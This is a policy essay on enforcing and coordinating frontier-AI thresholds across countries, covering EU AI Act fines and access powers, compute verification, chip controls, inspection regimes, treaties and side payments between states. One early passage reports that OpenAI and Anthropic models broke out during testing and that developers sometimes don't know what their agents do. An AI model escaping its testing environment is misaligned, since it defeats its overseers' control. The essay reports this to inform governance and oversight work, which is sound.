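The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it. The same maximum applies to withholding information or refusing access to a model, so a developer can't lower its maximum fine by obstructing the Commission to conceal a violation. The €15 million maximum applies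 to developers with turnover below €500 million. For a start-up with turnover of €50 million, it would be 30% of a year's revenue, though any fine must be proportionate.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets evaluators receive a model's weights, its source code and access to the computers that host it, up to the level of access the developer's own employees have. The Commission can make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. In urgent cases, it can also keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. The regulation has been in force since 10 August 2026 and gives the Commission five years from a violation to impose a fine, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

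By December 2026, the Commission had used only the mildest of these powers. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that a spokesman said on 11 September that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases.

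The Commission then turned to the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models during testing. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026). On 6 November it asked how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings before the end of the year or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information.

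### What the Commission can't easily reach

The testing incidents may fall outside the AI Act. Constantin reports that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption prevents the Commission from regulating testing. A Commission official read the exemption more narrowly in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market. On this reading, a developer could test a model trained with 10^27 FLOP for months without EU duties, which would begin only after the model had escaped and affected the market. Bloomberg's sources suggest treating the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

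The AI Office also has trouble finding out about incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said the office had learned of some from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that developers sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

A recall would not reach copies of published weights, and fines are hard to collect from a developer that has no assets or paying customers in Europe. The Brussels effect also gives such a developer little reason to comply, because it depends on companies wanting to sell in the European market.

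Staffing also limits enforcement. The AI Office had more than 140 staff in 2026, with just over 40 in its safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). It then added 38 people to monitor AI companies (McNeil, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, 2026). If all 38 joined the safety unit, it would have about 80 people. Christoph cites a recommendation of at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. The Commission can also consult a panel of 60 outside experts appointed in June (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026).

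Most countries would struggle to match even the Commission's existing team, and they can't simply rely on its findings. The Commission must protect business secrets it obtains in its proceedings, so a regulator in a smaller country may never see the evidence behind a decision. That regulator could easily copy the EU's threshold, but would have to enforce it with far fewer people and much less information.

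American resistance may make the Commission reluctant to use its heavier penalties. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg expects that formal proceedings could add to the tension. McNeil reports that antitrust fines on American companies had already irritated him. But those fines are also evidence that the EU does not always give way. It fined large technology companies billions of euros in a single week in July 2026.

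The Commission also has the less confrontational option of making a developer's commitments binding and taking no further action, if the developer offers commitments that would deal with a systemic risk. Christoph warns that accepting vague commitments would show developers that the AI Office is reluctant to confront them. He also notes that under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law for online platforms, the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the duties taking effect, but its early cases led to no fines in the first year. At a similar pace, the first fine for a general-purpose model would come after August 2027.

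### When does a fine deter?

A fine deters a purely profit-seeking developer if its size multiplied by its probability exceeds the gain from breaking the rule. The maximum fine for the developer with revenue of $50 billion is $1.5 billion, so a 20% chance of that fine has an expected cost of $300 million. Dividing the gain by the maximum fine gives the lowest probability that would deter the developer. The gains in the table are invented.

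| What the developer gains by breaking the rule | Value | Probability of the maximum fine needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| It saves the cost of a test | $20 million | 1.3% |
| It avoids safeguards that put customers off | $300 million | 20% |
| It releases a model months before a rival | $1 billion | 67% |
| It keeps a dominant position for a year | $2 billion | No probability is high enough |

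The EU's fines could therefore make developers do their tests and paperwork, even if the Commission rarely imposed them. The fines are much less likely to stop a developer that thinks it would lose its lead by delaying.

The 20% could be the product of three probabilities: a 50% chance that the Commission discovers the violation, an 80% chance that it then opens proceedings, and a 50% chance that it then imposes the maximum fine and defends it in court. If fear of American retaliation halved the chance of proceedings, the expected fine would fall from $300 million to $150 million. If better monitoring instead raised the chance of discovery to 90%, the expected fine would rise to $540 million with no change to the law.

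Losing access to the EU market could cost the developer more than the fine. If it earned a fifth of its revenue there at a 50% profit margin, six months of exclusion would cost it $2.5 billion in profit. A 10% chance of this would add $250 million to the expected cost of breaking the rule. But exclusion would also cut off European customers, and American-made chatbots have nearly all of the European market. The Commission could exclude a minor supplier with little disruption to Europeans, but excluding the largest would be politically much harder, so the threat is least believable against the companies with the most customers.

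### What outsiders can check

It is even harder for a country to discover that a developer has crossed a threshold when the developer is abroad and doesn't sell to that country. How much the country can learn depends on the kind of threshold.

Compute thresholds are the easiest to check because large training runs need many chips, which draw a lot of power. Few companies make these chips, so suppliers' records can show where many of them went. Smaller runs are harder to detect, so enforcement depends heavily on how high the threshold is set. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals for international agreements and found that most use compute thresholds, generally lower than those in national laws. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil propose 10^21 FLOP, Tolga Bilge 10^23, Robert Trager and colleagues 10^24, and the campaign group PauseAI 10^25.

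The table shows estimates of what a three-month training run at each threshold would require, assuming Nvidia A100 chips that run at 40% of their rated speed and draw 400 watts each.

| Threshold | Who uses or proposes it | Chips | Power for the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | California, New York, Illinois, South Korea | 100,000 | 40 megawatts |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU, PauseAI | 10,000 | 4 megawatts |
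| 10^24 FLOP | Trager and colleagues | 1,000 | 400 kilowatts |
| 10^23 FLOP | Bilge | 100 | 40 kilowatts |
| 10^21 FLOP | Miotti and Wasil | 1 | 400 watts |

A grid operator would notice a new customer that drew 40 megawatts, and a satellite might well show the building. The hardware for a run of 10^23 FLOP would fit in an ordinary server room, and the hardware for a run of 10^21 could fit under a desk. Newer chips are several times faster than the A100, which makes every run in the table easier to hide. A developer can also make a run harder to detect by spreading it over several sites or taking longer over it.

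Inspectors can't tell what a data centre's chips are doing just by looking at them. The same 100,000 chips could train one model with 10^26 FLOP, train ten with 10^25 FLOP each, or answer customers' questions. Inspectors would have to compare the chips' total capacity with the work their operators could account for. At 40% of their rated speed, 100,000 A100s can perform about 4 × 10^26 FLOP a year. If the operators could account for 95% of this, 2 × 10^25 FLOP would be missing, which is too little for a secret run of 10^26 FLOP but enough for two of 10^25. To rule out a single run of 10^24 FLOP, the inspectors would have to account for 99.75% of the total and also be sure that there were no undeclared chips.

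A low threshold can therefore be almost impossible to verify. This is a problem for agreements that would lower their threshold as training becomes more efficient. Suppose a treaty started at 10^26 FLOP and cut the threshold by two-thirds each year so that it kept covering models of the same capability. The threshold would fall below the missing 2 × 10^25 FLOP after about a year and a half. Inspectors would have to become more precise just as quickly, or a developer could hide a run above the threshold.

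A model's capability can't be measured by observing a facility from outside, because someone has to run the model. The EU's access rules would let an evaluator test a model thoroughly, but a government is unlikely to give a strategic rival the weights of its most advanced model. Evaluators would also need to know that the model they received was the one in use, and that the developer had no stronger model in reserve.

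Full access would still leave doubts about what evaluations show. Scholefield and colleagues describe evaluation as an immature science, in which small changes to a prompt's wording can alter the results significantly. They cite the UK's AI Security Institute, which said in 2024 that evaluations could not yet certify a system as safe. They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that a model that can't answer difficult biology questions is probably no help to someone building a weapon, but one that can answer them isn't necessarily dangerous. Weak results are reassuring only if the evaluators drew out the model's full ability. For strong results, Righetti suggests tests that would convince policymakers, such as a randomised trial of whether novices can do the work with a model's help.

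| Type of threshold | What outsiders can check from a distance | What they can check with full access | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Large data centres, power use, chip sales | Records of how the operator used the chips | Fairly high for very large runs, low for small ones |
| Capability | Little, unless the model is on sale or its weights are public | Test results under agreed conditions | Moderate that a capability is present, lower that it is absent |
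| Risk | Release method, reported incidents | Safeguards and the assumptions behind the estimate | Low |
| Developer size | Published accounts | Audited revenue, including affiliates | High for listed companies |

These ratings are judgements, and the one for compute describes what inspectors could achieve, not current practice, which relies on developers' own figures.

### Cutting off chips

A few governments acting together could also penalise a country that refused a common threshold by denying it new AI chips. They could do this because an American company designs most advanced AI chips, a Taiwanese company makes them, and a Dutch company builds the machines needed for production. The United States already restricts chip sales to China for its own strategic reasons, so China would probably see a safety condition as part of the same policy.

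Cutting off a country's chip supply works slowly because the country keeps the chips it already has. Suppose that each year 20% of them wear out and training becomes three times as efficient. After two years, the country has 64% of its chips, but each does nine times as much useful training as before. Although the country falls behind those that still buy chips, it can train models that would have needed 5.8 times its original computing capacity. A cut-off is therefore better suited to slowing a country in the race for leadership than to stopping a model that is already dangerous. It also gives the country a strong reason to develop its own chips, after which the cut-off no longer works.

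### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes an international organisation that would certify whole jurisdictions. It would set minimum standards and examine whether each country's laws and regulators met them, while national regulators would still supervise companies. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains contained AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also refuse to sell chips to those jurisdictions. The proposal borrows from civil aviation and from international rules against money laundering, where outside reviewers assess how well governments supervise their own industries.

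The pressure on a country to join depends on how much it sells to members. Suppose certification would cost each country $100 million a year, and exporters keep 10% of their sales as profit. A country that sells members $2 billion of AI-related goods a year would lose $200 million in profit by staying out, so it joins. One that sells them $500 million would lose only $50 million, so it stays out. If enough of its other customers join to triple its sales to members to $1.5 billion, staying out would cost it $150 million, and it joins too. An early group of large importers could therefore lead other countries to join in turn.

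Import bans work least well against the countries that matter most. If the United States stayed out of the agreement, members would have to give up American AI, which their own companies use every day. A ban on goods made with AI would also be very hard to enforce, because customs officers can't tell whether a model wrote the software in a car. An import ban wouldn't stop people from downloading published model weights either.

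Certification needs a standard, but it doesn't have to be a single number. Trager and colleagues suggested 10^24 FLOP, but reviewers could accept a threshold of 10^25 in one country and a well-designed capability test in another if both covered the models of concern. They could also refuse to certify a country that had adopted the agreed threshold but had no staff to enforce it. That makes certification the most direct way to address unequal regulatory capacity. It also gives reviewers a lot of discretion, and members might be tempted to certify an ally with weak enforcement.

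### Inspectors on the nuclear model

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the usual model for inspection by agreement. Countries declare their nuclear material, and inspectors measure it and compare the results with the records. If the agency finds that a country has broken its obligations, its board can report the country to the UN Security Council. In an AI version, countries would declare their chips and data centres, and inspectors would compare the chips' capacity with the computing work declared.

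The IAEA's experience shows how international inspection can fail. Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors visited its declared sites, and the agency discovered the programme's extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. Countries then drew up a stronger agreement, which gives inspectors more information and wider access. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in 2002 and later tested a bomb. The agency could report what it knew, but it could not force North Korea to comply.

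Training runs are harder to inspect than plutonium production. Plutonium lasts, so inspectors can look for it years after it was made. After a training run, the chips are used for other work and the model fits on a few disks. Inspectors who weren't recording during the run would have little to measure, and a company could copy the model to another country in hours.

AI inspections would also differ politically from nuclear ones. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five recognised nuclear powers accept inspections only at facilities they choose to offer, and most of the obligations fall on other countries. An AI inspectorate would have to work mainly in two of those five powers, the United States and China, because they train most frontier models. The nuclear comparison is therefore least helpful for the two countries where inspection is most needed.

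An inspectorate would need a common unit and detection limit. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, and aims to notice if that much goes missing. At a plant that handled 8 tonnes a year, inspectors who measured to within 1% could lose track of 80 kilograms, or ten bombs' worth. An AI inspectorate would likewise have to decide how much unexplained compute mattered. If it could reliably detect 10^25 FLOP, the EU and California could both rely on its findings while keeping their different thresholds. A country with a threshold of 10^24 could not, because inspectors would miss a run just above it. Countries could therefore choose different thresholds and still verify them, as long as each was at or above the shared detection limit.

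### A treaty that can stop development

Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional AI safety treaty. Two of them work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that warns about human extinction. Under the treaty, a developer whose model exceeds a compute threshold would undergo audits of the model, its security and the developer's governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could halt development if it found the risk unacceptable.

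The treaty needs a shared audit threshold so that the institutes know which models to examine. The exact number matters less than it would in a ban, because a developer who crosses it may continue if the audit goes well. If one country started audits at 10^25 FLOP and another at 5 × 10^25, only the first would audit models between those levels, but both could still halt the same dangerous models above the higher one.

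A shared way of deciding would matter more. Suppose five institutes examine each model independently. Each has a 10% chance of judging a safe model dangerous and a 30% chance of missing a dangerous one.

| Who can order a halt | Chance of halting a safe model | Chance of halting a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| Any one institute | 41% | 99.8% |
| A majority of the five | 0.9% | 84% |

Governments that care most about progress would want a majority vote, and those that care most about preventing catastrophe would want any single institute to be able to order a halt. If the institutes used the same tests, they would make some of the same mistakes, so the two rules would differ less in their results than if each institute's mistakes were independent.

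Countries that shared a threshold and a test could also treat the same model in opposite ways if they placed the burden of proof differently. Righetti's approach assumes that a regulator must show that a model is dangerous before stopping it, while Miotti and Wasil would make the developer show that it is safe. When a test is inconclusive, as many still are, development continues under the first rule and stops under the second.

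The institutes would also need powers that many of them lack. The UK has no frontier AI law, so its institute could recommend a halt but not order one, and an order from abroad would have no legal force there unless Parliament legislated for it. Scholefield and colleagues list institutes in North America, Europe, Japan and Singapore, but none in China. The network therefore could not halt Chinese developers, who are the most likely to publish a model that others had held back.

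Some of the proposals in their review go further and need a single threshold across countries. Bilge would reserve training above 10^23 FLOP for a single international laboratory and prohibit it above 2.5 × 10^25. Miotti and Wasil would give a joint laboratory a monopoly above 10^24. If one country set the limit for private companies at 10^23 and another at 10^25, a developer could use 100 times as much training compute in the second country as the first allowed, and the monopoly would fail. Miotti and Wasil would have governments meet at least once a year to review their threshold, and every country would have to apply the new one at the same time.

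## What do compensating payments between countries change?

A treaty binds only the countries that join it. A country that expects to lose from a common threshold will usually stay out, even if the others would gain far more than it would lose. The others may be able to bring it in by giving it money, technology or access.

### Who acts and who pays

Suppose a strict uniform threshold is worth 12 to country A, which fears misuse of foreign models, and −4 to country B, whose developers would bear most of the cost. Different national thresholds are worth 5 to A and 1 to B.

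| Arrangement | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different thresholds | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Uniform threshold | 12 | −4 | 8 |
| Uniform threshold, and A pays B 6 | 6 | 2 | 8 |

The uniform threshold has the higher total, but B refuses it because B's payoff would fall from 1 to −4. B needs a payment of at least 5 to make up for this loss, and A can afford to pay up to 7 because it gains 7 from uniformity. Any payment between 5 and 7 makes both countries prefer the uniform threshold. B's developers still have to do the work the threshold requires, but A pays for it.

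A refusal becomes more likely as more countries take part. *The Politics of Global Public Goods* (Harstad, 2024) shows this with countries whose gains vary around a positive average. For example, if each country's gain is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 3, the average is 1 and each country has a 75% chance of gaining. The chance that all of them gain is 24% for five countries and 6% for ten, even though the expected total gain rises with each added country.

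Governments often compensate each other with a concession on another issue instead of money. The compensating country can give up less this way, because the concession may be worth more to the recipient than the compensating country loses by making it. If A spent 2 helping B build a testing laboratory worth 6 to B, A would end up with 10 and B with 2.

### Paying for different rules

Payments can also support rules that differ between countries. Suppose a third arrangement, in which B applies lighter duties to its smaller developers, gives A 11 and B −1. Without a payment, B would refuse this too, since it gets 1 from national thresholds. But if A pays B 4, A gets 7 and B gets 3, and both do better than under the uniform threshold with a payment of 6. Countries that can pay each other have a reason to choose the arrangement with the highest total and divide the gains. They choose a uniform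 threshold only if its total is the highest.

Heyen and McGinty, in *Harmonic Cost Sharing*, study how much countries save by dividing work unequally. Suppose countries A and B must carry out 20 model evaluations a year between them. Each additional evaluation costs more than the last, and the cost rises three times as fast in B. A year's x evaluations cost x²/2 million dollars in A and 3x²/2 million dollars in B.

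| Division of the work | Cost in A | Cost in B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 evaluations each | $50 million | $150 million | $200 million |
| 15 in A and 5 in B | $112.5 million | $37.5 million | $150 million |

The unequal division saves $50 million. If B then pays A $37.5 million, each country bears $75 million. Heyen and McGinty propose such transfers, which share costs equally while the work is done where it is cheapest. They find that the saving is larger when countries' costs differ more.

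Exempting reluctant countries is an alternative to paying them. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change exempted developing countries from cutting their emissions. *Side Payments of Exceptions* argues that this exemption put fairness ahead of efficiency, and that an efficient treaty would instead pay countries that can cut emissions cheaply or that gain little from doing so.

### Why reluctance pays

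A may not know how much B would lose from a strict threshold. B then has a reason to exaggerate its losses and hold out for a payment of 7 when 5 would be enough. In *Harmonization and Side Payments in Political Cooperation*, Harstad (2007) asks when countries would do better to rule out such bargaining in advance. He works through the same questions in detail in a chapter of his doctoral thesis, *Organizing Cooperation* (2003).

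In the thesis, two countries negotiate over who will clean up one unit of pollution, and a share e of each country's pollution crosses the border. Each country places either a high or a low value on clean air, and the other does not know which. A uniform rule makes each country clean up half of that unit.

If the shares can differ, the country that cares less gets a better deal because it can wait more easily. An eager country therefore gains by pretending to be reluctant. A reluctant country can prove its reluctance only by delaying the talks for longer than an eager country could bear. If the rule must be uniform and payments are ruled out, neither country gains by waiting, so they agree at once.

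The table applies Harstad's formulas to a case in which each country values a unit of clean air at either 5% or 10% more than it costs, and one country could do all the cleanup. It shows the countries' expected total gain, scaled so that a uniform rule without payments equals 100.

| What the countries may negotiate | 10% of pollution crosses the border | 40% crosses |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform rule, no payments | 100 | 100 |
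| Uniform rule, payments allowed | 83 | 83 |
| Different rules, no payments | 83 | 83 |
| Different rules, payments allowed | 109 | 89 |

Payments make a uniform rule worse because the countries haggle over them, which delays agreement. If each year of delay reduces the value of an agreement by 10%, one reluctant country delays it by about two years, and two reluctant countries by almost five.

But payments can also shorten the delay when rules may differ. If little pollution crosses the border, a reluctant country can offer to pay the other to do the work. An eager country would not make that offer, because it would give up cleaner air at home, so the offer is a fairly convincing sign of reluctance. When 10% of pollution crosses the border, the offer cuts the delay caused by one reluctant country from about two and a half years to less than six months.

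Without payments, a uniform rule does at least as well as different rules if

h[2(v − 1)(1 − 2e)/e − 1] ≤ 3

where v is the average value of clean air for each unit of cost, and h is an eager country's net gain from a uniform agreement divided by a reluctant country's. In the example, v is 1.075 and h is 2, so the left-hand side is 0.4 when 10% of pollution crosses the border and about −1.9 when 40% does. The condition favours uniform rules when much of the harm crosses borders, when countries are similar and when the agreement is only modestly valuable. By this formula, different rules without payments can win only if an eager country would gain even by acting alone.

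Harstad's other conditions concern payments:

- If the rule must be uniform, it is always better to prohibit payments.
- If the countries are going to allow payments anyway, they should also allow different rules.
- Prohibiting both payments and different rules is better than allowing both when e is close to one half, the countries are similar and there is little room for rules to differ.
- If rules may differ and no more than half of the harm crosses borders, prohibiting payments alone helps when the countries are very unequal, the agreement is valuable, little of the harm crosses and there is little room for rules to differ.

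A published model can harm people anywhere, so e would be close to one half for two countries of similar size. This appears to favour a uniform threshold without payments, but only if every country gains from a uniform agreement, as Harstad assumes, and B loses 4. He notes that the others would need payments or different rules to bring in such a country, which weakens the case for uniformity. His result therefore applies only to countries that would all accept a common threshold but disagree about how to share the burden.

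### Tough negotiators

A government may also gain by sending a negotiator who is less keen on an agreement than the government itself, because the others then have to offer more. Harstad published a model of this in 2008 and summarises it in *The Politics of Global Public Goods*. In the model, countries choose their delegates before they know exactly how much a project will cost, and the delegates then divide the gains equally between them. The project goes ahead only if the delegates' combined gains exceed its cost.

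Suppose the project is a uniform threshold whose cost to each country could turn out up to 6 higher or lower than expected. Under Harstad's formula, two countries that gain 4 on average each send a delegate who values the threshold at 5 less than the country does. A, which gains 12, sends a delegate who values it at 7, and B, which loses 4, sends one who values it at −9. The table compares A and B with two countries whose gains are closer together, at 6 and 2.

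| | Chance of agreement if the countries gain 12 and −4 | Chance if they gain 6 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No payments | 17% | 67% |
| Payments, delegates who share their countries' views | 83% | 83% |
| Payments, tough delegates | 42% | 42% |

Payments help the unequal countries even though both send tough delegates. The similar countries would have done better without payments, since both probably gain without them and the prospect of a payment only makes them bargain harder. Adding countries makes the problem worse because each bears less of the loss if the talks fail. With ten countries and the same average gain, the chance of an agreement with payments falls to 8%.

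For AI, this suggests using payments to bring in countries that would otherwise refuse, but not in talks between similar countries that already want strict rules. Doing both in one agreement may be difficult, because a willing country that sees a reluctant one being paid may become reluctant too.

### Will the payment arrive?

No world government can force A to keep paying or B to keep its threshold. Ethan Kapstein's *Side Payments in World Politics* (2025) examines when promises of payment are credible. According to Princeton SPIA's *When Do Side Payments Between Countries Generate Positive Results*, a summary from his university, he finds that both sides are more likely to keep a deal if the payment is inexpensive and politically easy to make. The countries must also want different things. Payments work less well when a country can enjoy the benefits of an agreement without joining it,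 or when either government has a poor reputation for keeping its word. Rich countries, for example, have paid developing countries billions of dollars less in climate finance than they promised.

Suppose A's and B's gains are yearly, and B must adopt the strict threshold before it knows whether A will pay. B needs 5 a year. If A promises 6 but B thinks there is only an 80% chance of receiving it, the promise is worth 4.8 to B, and B refuses. A could promise more, but it will not go above 7. If B thinks the chance of payment is below 71%, even a promise of 7 is worth less than 5, and no deal is possible.

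B could also break the deal. If A paid for ten years in advance, B could take the 60 and return to its old threshold a year later. If A instead paid 6 each year, B would gain 5 by going back but lose the 6. Kapstein likewise recommends thinking of side payments as a continuing flow, and expects them to be small for that reason.

### The Montreal Protocol

The main precedent is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It gave developing countries ten extra years to phase out the main ones. It also stopped members from trading in them with countries outside the treaty, so a country that stayed out lost suppliers and customers. China and India still did not join until the early 1990s, after members had agreed to set up a fund for developing countries' costs.

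That fund, the Multilateral Fund, had a budget of $160 million for 1991–1993 and has one of $965 million for 2024–2026. Its budgets since 1991 total $6.2 billion, or about $170 million a year. It has awarded $4.5 billion in grants to 144 developing countries, according to its *Pioneering environmental change*. The grants average about $425,000 across 10,584 projects. These are small, continuing payments of the kind Kapstein expects to work.

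The fund's rules leave countries relatively little to gain by exaggerating their costs. Its current work includes cutting HFCs, which replaced earlier refrigerator chemicals and warm the climate but do not destroy ozone. For a first cut of 10%, countries that use small amounts of HFCs to service equipment receive a fixed sum between $135,000 and $360,000, depending on how much they use (Multilateral Fund, 2025). Those that commit to a deeper cut receive 20% more. For makers of household refrigerators, the usual maximum is $13.76 per kilogram, with more for small firms. Production capacity added after a cut-off date does not qualify, which stops companies from building factories to get money for converting them. A country must also report how it used one instalment by the time it asks for the next.

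These rules took a long time to negotiate. In 2016, the treaty's members asked for guidelines on HFC costs within two years, but the fund's committee did not agree on them until December 2024. In 2025, the committee's members included seven developing countries and seven others, with China and the United States among them. Harstad's models would predict delay in such a negotiation, though the technical detail probably contributed to it too.

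Countries have phased out about 99% of the ozone-destroying chemicals the treaty controls, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by around 2040. *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025), from the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency, finds developing countries ahead of schedule in cutting HCFCs, an intermediate group of chemicals, but criticises the fund for spending too little. The fund approved $138 million for projects in 2025, according to the Multilateral Fund's *2025* (2025), although its three-year budget averages $322 million a year. Affordable substitutes and the trade limits also helped, so the treaty's results do not show how much the payments alone achieved.

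An AI agreement would lack several of these advantages. The fund pays factories to switch to safer chemicals that do the same job, but a developer that gives up a dangerous model may have no safe substitute with the same abilities. Nobody can price the loss of a technological lead as confidently as the fund can estimate the cost of replacing a kilogram of a chemical.

A ten-year grace period would be much riskier for AI than for ozone-depleting chemicals. Damage to the ozone layer builds up from everyone's emissions, so small users could wait without undoing the others' progress. With AI, a single country could publish a dangerous model during its grace period and expose everyone. The delay would do little harm in a country with no developer near the frontier, but that country would have little reason to ask for it.

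Banned chemicals leave traces in the air that other countries can measure, but a secret training run leaves no comparable trace. In 2018, atmospheric measurements revealed unexpected emissions of one banned chemical, and scientists later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Multilateral Fund has since set aside $9.25 million for pilot projects in regional monitoring, according to its *Landmark decisions define 98th meeting Executive Committee*.

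### What could countries receive for joining an AI agreement?

In a 2025 paper, Claire Dennis, Sam Manning and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) distinguish three ways to share the benefits of AI: sharing the resources for building AI, access to AI systems, or money. Countries might share them to support development abroad or strengthen alliances, as well as to win agreement to a threshold. Each has different risks when offered as compensation for accepting a rule.

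| Payment | Could it spread dangerous capability? | Can the giver withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Yes, if the recipient spends it on chips or developers | Only future instalments |
| Access to a model on the developer's computers | To some extent, through misuse or training on its outputs | Yes |
| A model's weights | Yes, including to anyone who later steals them | No |
| Computing time in a foreign data centre | Yes, if the recipient can train large models | Yes |
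| Chips | Yes | No, only future deliveries |
| Testing staff, software and training | A little, since testers learn how to draw out dangerous abilities | Partly |

Testing capacity spreads the least dangerous capability and helps the recipient enforce the agreement. It could remove much of the burden of joining for a country whose regulator has few technical staff. But it offers little to a government that wants its own AI industry, so on its own it would mostly attract countries that don't strongly object to the threshold.

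Remote access to models and computing time are worth more to most recipients, and they are safer to give because the giver can monitor and stop both. For example, a data centre could let a country's researchers use up to 10^24 FLOP a year, enough for a great deal of research but not for a training run at the EU's threshold. But the giver's ability to stop the payment also makes it less credible to the recipient, who might worry about losing access during an unrelated dispute.

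Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) proposes a bargain between countries that includes access to chips and AI's benefits. The name recalls Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered civilian nuclear technology to other countries. Members would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of safe AI, and prevent countries outside the group from undermining these commitments. The United States and its allies could offer this bargain because they control most of the supply chain for advanced chips.

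Atoms for Peace also shows the danger of compensating countries with technology. In its first nuclear test, in 1974, India used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes and the United States had supplied with heavy water. Chips also have both harmless and dangerous uses. O'Keefe's requirement that members regulate their developers reduces this risk, but only while a member enforces its rules.

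### Chips by tier

The US government's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, came closest to setting explicit terms for access to chips. It sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies and partners could buy advanced chips with few restrictions, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none. Most other countries could import about 50,000 advanced chips each over roughly two years. A government could double this limit by signing an agreement with the United States on issues such as export controls and technology security.

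The limits allowed recipients to train models above the thresholds in frontier AI laws. An Nvidia H100 chip is rated at about 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of that speed, 50,000 chips could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about two months. Under the rule, orders of up to about 1,700 chips also did not count towards a country's limit, and even 1,700 chips could reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in less than six months.

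A country that received chips as compensation would keep them if it later abandoned the agreement, and ending deliveries would take years to have much effect. Chips are therefore safest to give to a country that would enforce the threshold even after deliveries stopped, but such a country may need the least persuading to adopt it.

The rule also required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations, but exempted open-weight models. It could therefore have slowed sales of chips and closed models without stopping a company from publishing the weights of an equally capable model.

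The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, before most of its requirements took effect. Officials argued that it would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with the many countries in the middle tier. Those countries therefore had no chance to show how much they would concede for more chips. The rule mainly required security and export controls, so even if many countries had applied, that would not have shown they would accept a frontier threshold in return for chips.

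### Paying for safety out of the race

Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, proposes a voluntary scheme in which companies in the race pay for safety themselves. A matchmaker would arrange deals in which AI companies share computing power, data or research, and would charge a fee on each deal to fund safety research. The fee is Pigouvian, meaning it equals the harm the deal causes to others by speeding up the race.

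The proposal builds on a model by Tan (2025), in which companies race even when the leader should expect to lose money. Suppose developing an advanced system costs $100 billion, the runner-up gets 10% of the prize, and there is a 10% chance of a failure that costs each company $1 trillion. The leader breaks even only if the prize is worth at least $247 billion, but companies start racing once it is worth $139 billion. The cost of failure does not deter them because each company bears it whether it leads or follows. With these figures, companies would stop racing at a loss once safety research had reduced the chance of failure to 1.25%.

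The matchmaker can collect fees only if companies gain more from a deal than they pay. Kapelko expects this to hold comfortably for large companies, but the fee rises with the damage it is meant to cover. Suppose safety researchers have five years before release, safety improves at a rate of 0.2 a year in the model, and companies' values grow by 30% a year. Two equal companies would then accept the fee only if each was worth at least about a quarter of the possible damage, which is about $245 billion for damage of $1 trillion and about $25 trillion for damage of $100 trillion. More valuable deals would not solve this, because the fee rises in proportion to the gain.

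The deals also spread capability by design, since companies join them to build better systems sooner. Kapelko acknowledges that some safety research also improves capabilities. If too much of the money goes to that kind of research, arranging more deals does not solve the problem. The proposal is for companies. Governments would probably find it harder to use, because a matchmaker for the United States and China would have to persuade each country to strengthen the other's developers.

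### Is there a price for the leading powers?

Payments in technology work especially badly between rivals. Suppose A could offer B chips that are worth 5 to B and cost A 5 to supply. If the chips also narrow A's lead over B, a further loss of 3 to A, then A loses 8 in total. That is more than the 7 it gains from the uniform threshold, so A does not make the offer.

Payments avoid part of this problem, but they might need to be far larger than any governments have made under the Montreal Protocol. Suppose a leading power thinks a strict threshold would cost it $500 billion a year in lost leadership, and the rest of the world would gain $300 billion a year if it accepted. No payment could leave both sides better off. If the leading power concluded that the threshold would also spare it $250 billion a year in expected harm, its net loss would fall to $250 billion a year, and an annual payment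 between $250 billion and $300 billion would work. Evidence about the risks could therefore do more to secure agreement than a larger offer. A government that saw its lead as essential to national survival might refuse any payment.

The United States and China can offer each other restraint, which no third country can buy for them. If each would slow down once it trusted the other to do the same, they would need verification more than compensation.

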